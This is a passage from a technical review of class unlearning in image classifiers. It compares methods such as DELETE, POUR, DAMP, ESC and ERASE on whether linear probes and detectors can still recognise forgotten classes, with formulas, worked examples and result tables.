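| Retrained reference | 77.4 | 67.3 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 46.4 | 30.4 |
| UNSIR, ordinary head | 85.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| UNSIR, class-mean head | 31.2 | 28.7 | 35.2 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 23.0 |
| SCRUB, class-mean head | 60.7 | 62.8 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 54.3 |
| Random label, class-mean head | 85.7 | 81.5 | 59.2 | 66.4 | 32.8 | 36.6 |

With class-mean heads, the five methods Gao and colleagues tried scored well below the reference in 19 of 30 cases. They describe this pattern as consistent, which is true of UNSIR, but random labelling and SalUn each scored that low in only two of six settings.

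For one CIFAR-10 class, UNSIR lowered retain accuracy from 94.0% to 91.8% with either a class-mean head or an ordinary one. On Tiny-ImageNet, retain accuracy fell from 65.3% to 64.7% with an ordinary head and to 60.8% with a class-mean head. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence that a class can be separable, since the linear probe lost most of its accuracy on that class while accuracy on the other nine fell by only about two points. A small neural network might still recover more of the class than the linear probe, as it did after LEACE.

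### Training the extractor behind a frozen head

Freezing the head also stops it from doing the forgetting. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, test their method DELETE this way. DELETE trains on forget images alone, and its loss measures how far the model's probabilities $q$ are from a target $p$. For forget class $u$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl([p_u,1-p_u]\,\|\,[q_u,1-q_u]\bigr)+(1-p_u)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q).$$

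KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. The first part depends only on the probability of the forget class. The second compares $\hat p$ and $\hat q$, which describe how the remaining probability divides among the other classes. Random labelling puts all the remaining probability on one wrong class. DELETE sets $p_u$ to zero and keeps the original model's proportions for the other classes. For the image of C in the first section, with probabilities 0.05, 0.04 and 0.91 for A, B and C, DELETE's target is 0.55, 0.45 and 0, which is also the output after deleting row C.

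When Zhou and colleagues flattened the proportions moderately, accuracy on retained test images fell from 95.0% to 76.9%. Flattening them further reduced it to 18.8%. Forget accuracy stayed at zero both times.

With the head frozen, DELETE reduced accuracy on the target CIFAR-10 class to 0% and kept 95.4% accuracy on the retained classes, compared with 95.1% after retraining. Boundary Expand, which uses a temporary extra class, left accuracy at 69.6% on the target class and 39.1% on the retained classes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that methods like Boundary Expand remove a class mainly by changing the classifier.

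Freezing the head guarantees that any forgetting comes from the extractor, but the extractor can give the old head the features it needs to produce the target outputs while keeping the class distinguishable. In the three-class example, suppose training moves the images of C from around (−1, −1) to around (3, 2.8). The old head scores them 3 for A, 2.8 for B and −5.8 for C, which gives almost exactly DELETE's target probabilities. Images of A are still near (1, 0) and images of B near (0, 1), so the images of C form a separate cluster that a new head can easily identify.

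DELETE's target may help hold that cluster together, because similar forget images get similar proportions. When Cai and colleagues used DELETE to forget 20 CIFAR-100 classes, a linear probe still recognised 75.1% of forget images, close to the 75.5% they report for a retrained network on this dataset. DELETE may therefore nearly match retraining, but it leaves the forgotten classes easy to recognise.

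### Losses that act on the features

Other methods define the loss on the features themselves. Jeon and colleagues propose COLA ("collapse and align"), which first trains the extractor to pull the features of each retained class together, without using forget images, in the hope that the forget class will no longer occupy a separate region of feature space. It then trains the whole network normally on retained data. On their Information Difference Index, COLA came much closer to the retrained reference than SalUn did.

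MUDA, a method by Seo and colleagues, adds their dimensional-alignment measure to the loss so that features of the forget set come to vary along the same directions as features of the retained set. A high value is therefore not independent evidence of forgetting in a network trained this way.

Ha and colleagues built Spotter as a defence against their own five-image test. It adds one term that scatters the forget class's features and another that protects predictions for images near that class. Scattering defeats the five-image test, but a probe trained on thousands of labelled images may still find a direction that separates the class.

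### Does it matter which weights change?

SalUn assumes that some weights matter more than others for forgetting a class. It applies random labelling to the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the forget images. Habbati and colleagues compared this half with a random half and with all the weights, using the same loss, learning rate and training length. They repeated the comparison for ten classes and three random seeds.

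On CIFAR-10, a nearest-centre test with five labelled images had an accuracy on the forget class of 93.2% after SalUn, 93.9% for the version using a random half of the weights and 93.6% for the version using all of them. A statistical test confirmed that the three versions were equal to within five points. Accuracy was 41.5% in retrained networks and 25.5% in an untrained one. On CIFAR-100, the five-image test was too noisy to show whether the three versions were equivalent, but their linear-probe scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

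SalUn's choice of weights also depended little on the class being forgotten. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap of two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. Two random halves of the weights overlap by 0.333 on average. On CIFAR-10, the selection for one forget class overlapped by 0.397 with selections for other classes and by 0.395 with selections based on retained images.

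They attribute the equal results to gradient concentration. Most of the gradient falls on the last layers before SalUn selects any weights, so every selection changes much the same part of the network. But the class also remained readable by a linear probe in their experiment on early layers alone (described with the layer-by-layer measurements). Neither the choice of weights nor their depth made the class unreadable, so the loss is more likely the reason it remains readable.

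All these experiments used random labelling, so the choice of weights may still matter for other losses. Gao and colleagues' results support the emphasis on what training optimises, since changing the head that UNSIR trained against lowered the probe's score on a CIFAR-10 class by 54 points.

### Projecting out one direction

A projection removes a class's direction from the features without any training. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, use the forget class's row in the head as that direction. For class C with row $w_C$, they multiply every image's features by

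$$P=I-\frac{w_Cw_C^\top}{\|w_C\|^2}.$$

The fraction picks out the part of the features that lies along $w_C$, and subtracting it from the identity leaves everything at right angles to $w_C$. In the three-class example, $w_C=(-1,-1)$ and $\|w_C\|^2=2$, so

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Features before | Features after |
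|---|---|---|
| Centre of A | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Centre of B | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Centre of C | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| New image of C | (−0.9, −1.1) | (0.1, −0.1) |

The old head now gives the new image scores of 0.1 for A, −0.1 for B and 0 for C, so it predicts A. The score for C is zero for every image, because $P$ has removed the only direction that affects row C's output.

Le and colleagues prove that this projection is optimal under neural collapse. If the class means are evenly spaced, projecting one out leaves the others evenly spaced, which is the best arrangement for telling them apart. The projection maps images of the forget class to the origin, where the head gives every retained class the same probability, a result they call complete forgetting.

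The projection stops the old head from recognising the class, but a new head with suitable constants can still recognise it. In the example, no images of A or B lie near the origin, (0, 0). The nearest-centre test gives the new image −0.15 for A, −0.35 for B and 0 for C, so it labels the image C. Cai and colleagues found the same in trained networks, where a linear probe recognised 77.9% of images from 20 forgotten CIFAR-100 classes after the projection.

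The projection, which Le and colleagues call POUR-P, doesn't change the extractor's weights. It affects the outputs in the same way as changing the head's weights from $W$ to $WP$, since $W(P\phi(x))=(WP)\phi(x)$. Whether it hides more than that change to the head would depends on whether outsiders receive the projected features $P\phi(x)$ or the original features $\phi(x)$.

Le and colleagues also present heat maps of the image regions that contribute to a class's score. After POUR-P, the map for the forgotten class goes blank, which they take as a sign that the unlearning reached the pretrained extractor. But a score that is zero for every image has zero gradient, so its map would go blank whatever the extractor computes.

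A second version, POUR-D, does change the weights, by training the extractor on forget images to produce the projected features itself. On CIFAR-10, it reduced forget accuracy to 0.4% and retain accuracy from 94.5% to 92.9%. On forget images, its CKA similarity to a retrained network rose only from 0.26 to 0.31.

### Choosing directions from the data

POUR-P can damage a retained class that also uses the forget class's direction, as related classes often do. DAMP, the depth-dependent method of Hatami and colleagues, tries to avoid this by removing only what the retained classes can't account for. At each stage of the network, it averages the features of each class, puts the retained averages into a matrix $R$, and subtracts from the forget average $\mu_f$ everything that a combination of them can reproduce:

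$$d=\mu_f-RR^{+}\mu_f .$$

Here $R^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$, so $RR^{+}$ projects onto the retained averages. DAMP scales $d$ to length 1, calls it $q$, and edits the weights $W$ of the next layer:

$$W'=W\left(I-\alpha\,qq^\top\right).$$

The strength $\alpha$ grows with depth and with how well a probe separates forget images from retained ones. Since $q$ is orthogonal to every retained average, the edit doesn't change the next layer's response to those averages, although it can change the response to individual images.

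DAMP has nothing to remove when the retained averages span the whole feature space. In the three-class example, combinations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) can produce any point, including the centre of C, so $d$ is zero. The same may happen in real networks with few features and many classes. The last stage of Hatami and colleagues' five-layer network has 128 features, and removing ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet leaves 190 averages, which will usually span all 128 dimensions.

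This may partly explain why DAMP reduced accuracy on the retained classes much more in some tests than in others. On Tiny-ImageNet, removing ten classes cut that accuracy from 54.8% to 34.7% in the five-layer network, but only from 53.3% to 52.1% in a ResNet-18, which has 512 features. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer classes than the five-layer network has features, that network lost only 0.2 points.

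The method also needed manual adjustment. For vision transformers on Tiny-ImageNet, Hatami and colleagues added 3 to every removal strength $\alpha$. A strength of 1 removes the component along a direction completely, while a strength of 3 reverses that component and doubles its size, so those results don't come from a projection.

ESC, from Lee and colleagues, needs only forget images. It uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which their features are largest, drops the first few per cent of these directions, and projects every image's features onto the rest. The method takes one pass over the forget images, but the directions it drops may also matter to other classes. In one of the paper's networks, the original features of any two classes had a cosine similarity above 0.5.

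On CIFAR-100, with ten classes forgotten, ESC lowered the probe's accuracy on those classes from 69.4% to 0.6%, but also lowered it on the other classes from 70.5% to 65.7%. A gentler version, ESC-T, learns which entries of the directions to remove. It left the probe with 8.1% accuracy on the forgotten classes and did not reduce accuracy on the others. With a pretrained vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, ESC lowered accuracy on the forgotten classes from 90.5% to 0.2% without reducing it on the others.

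These low scores depend on the type of test. Cai and colleagues trained detectors to separate forget images from retained ones after 20 CIFAR-100 classes had been forgotten. The detectors reached an AUC of about 95% for both ESC and POUR-P. The forget images still had features unlike those of any retained class.

### Moving a class onto the retained classes

To get below that level, ERASE (Cai and colleagues, November 2026) alters the features of each forget image so that they could belong to a retained class, called the image's target. It does this before a service releases the features, which is the remedy described in the first section. This is the closest match to last-layer transfer, where the operator has a frozen extractor and can choose what to send out.

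A new classifier can identify an edited image only if its features differ in distribution from those of real images of the target class. Let $Q$ be the distribution of edited features, $P$ the distribution of real ones, and $\pi$ the share of the forget class that goes to this target. If all classes are equally common and the old head assigns the edited images to their targets, the best possible classifier recognises at most

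$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{\pi-1-\ln\pi}$$

of them. With images spread evenly over 80 retained classes, the denominator is about 3.4, so a divergence of 0.1 allows at most 3% recognition. With only two retained classes it is 0.19, and the same divergence allows up to 52%. Spreading the images over many targets helps because edited images are then a small minority among the real images of each target.

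The divergence is zero only if the edited images match the target class in shape as well as location. Suppose the two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 for C and 0.3 and 0.1 for A. Shifting C's centre onto A's moves the new image from (−0.9, −1.1) to (1.1, −0.1). But the shifted images are too narrowly spread in the first feature and too widely spread in the second, so a classifier can learn to detect the difference. ERASE also rescales each image's distance from the centre, here by 0.3/0.1 = 3 in the first feature and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 in the second, which moves the image to (1.3, −0.05).

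When features vary together, the same operation requires covariance matrices. Let $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ be the mean and covariance of the forget class, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ those of the target. Then features $f$ become

$$\mu_k+\Gamma(f-\mu_c),\qquad \Gamma=\Sigma_c^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_c^{1/2}\Sigma_k\Sigma_c^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_c^{-1/2}.$$

For bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, this is optimal transport, which turns one cluster into the other while moving the points as little as possible on average. Different images of the forget class also keep different features.

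The service applies the edit in several steps.

1. It drops every direction that the head ignores, for all images, because probes could otherwise recover the class from those directions.
2. It runs the old head and selects images that the head assigns to a forget class.
3. It draws a random retained class as each selected image's target, and keeps that choice if the same image comes back.
4. It transports the features to the target.
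5. It moves the features of every image, selected or not, along the row of its target or predicted class until the head is confident of that class.

The basic version of ERASE predicts each target's location from the head's rows and some overall averages, and takes the target's shape from the forget classes. A second version, ERASE-M, uses the mean and covariance of every class, which the service must have stored before the deletion request. The basic version produced the earlier result in which a linear probe missed 20 forgotten CIFAR-100 classes but a detector found them with an AUC of 90.4%. After ERASE-M, the detector's AUC was 50.4%, close to chance.

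The next table averages results over 21 combinations of model and number of forgotten classes. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of forget images recognised.

| Edit | Linear probe | Small neural network | Detector AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 82.7 | 96.5 |
| LEACE, which equalises class means | 22.8 | 71.0 | 94.7 |
| Transport to one cluster covering all retained classes | 0.13 | 9.1 | 83.4 |
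| ERASE-M | 0.04 | 0.09 | 54.1 |

A single broad cluster works less well, probably because it puts many images in the gaps between retained classes, where real images rarely fall. Matching location but not shape also works less well. When Cai and colleagues shifted the centres without rescaling, the detector's AUC rose to 73.8%.

All of this assumes that the service keeps the extractor and head private. Someone who has a photograph and a copy of the extractor can compute the original features and ignore the edited ones. In last-layer transfer, operators often choose public extractors, and several of Cai and colleagues' tests use CLIP and DINOv2, which anyone can download. With a public extractor, ERASE could at most protect people whose features a service releases without their photographs. The service must also keep the transport's parameters secret, since someone who knew them could try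 to reverse the transport.

### What the edits cost other tasks

Retain accuracy measures only the classes that the current head covers, so an edit can leave it unchanged and still harm later tasks. Cai and colleagues tested for such harm by training new classifiers on the edited features to recognize people and ImageNet classes that the original head did not cover. Both versions of ERASE kept most of the original accuracy. Accuracy was far lower when the researchers instead gave all images with the same target one fixed vector, so the differences between images that transport preserves are useful for new tasks.

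The result is encouraging but limited, because ERASE transports only images that the old head classifies as a forget class. It probably leaves most images in an unrelated task unchanged. The hardest case would be a new task whose classes are closely related to the forgotten one.

Le and colleagues' results on labelling every pixel of a photograph suggest that removing a class makes the model worse at recognizing related classes. Removing dogs with POUR lowered the average overlap score of the retained classes by 6.3 points, and removing cats lowered it by 7.4, compared with 1.4 for bicycles and 1.6 for chairs. The retained classes include several other animals, which the model probably recognizes using some of the same features as dogs and cats.

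A projection can also disable another head that shares the extractor. In the three-class example, suppose a second task uses rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so its answer depends on the sum of the two features. After the projection, the sum is zero for every image. Refitting the second head can't help, because the information is gone from its input. An invertible linear change would preserve that information, but it would also leave the forgotten class just as recognisable.

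The operator could apply the edit only to the features that one head or one customer receives. The other tasks then keep working, but the forgotten class remains recognisable to everyone who gets unedited features.

Le and colleagues ran one experiment on last-layer transfer. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, trained only a head to classify tissue in medical images, and then removed one class. For their retrained reference model, they refit only the head.

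| | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5 | 96.8 |
| Head refitted without the class | 88.7 | 0.0 |
| POUR-P, extractor unchanged | 87.1 | 0.0 |
| POUR-D, extractor trained | 81.1 | 7.9 |
| DELETE | 72.8 | 0.0 |

Refitting the head gave the best results on both retain and forget accuracy, and it also removed the influence of these tissue images exactly if ImageNet pretraining used none of them. Training the extractor with POUR-D lowered retain accuracy by 6.4 points and left forget accuracy above zero. The comparison is uneven because POUR-D and DELETE had to work without the retained images, which a refit requires. But an operator who has those images, or their stored features, gains nothing from POUR-D here unless the aim is to make the class unrecognisable.

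In earlier work, *Disposable Transfer Learning for Selective Source Task Unlearning*, Koh, Shon and colleagues (2023) tried to remove an entire source task so that the owner of a pretrained model could release a version that works only for the new task. After transfer, they train the network so that gradients from different batches of the source data point in conflicting directions, which makes the source task hard to relearn. They test this by measuring how well the network relearns from part of the source data or from other tasks. The method greatly reduced relearning and kept accuracy on the new task. It may suit an owner who wants a single-purpose model, but an operator who runs many heads on one extractor would no longer have a reason to share it.
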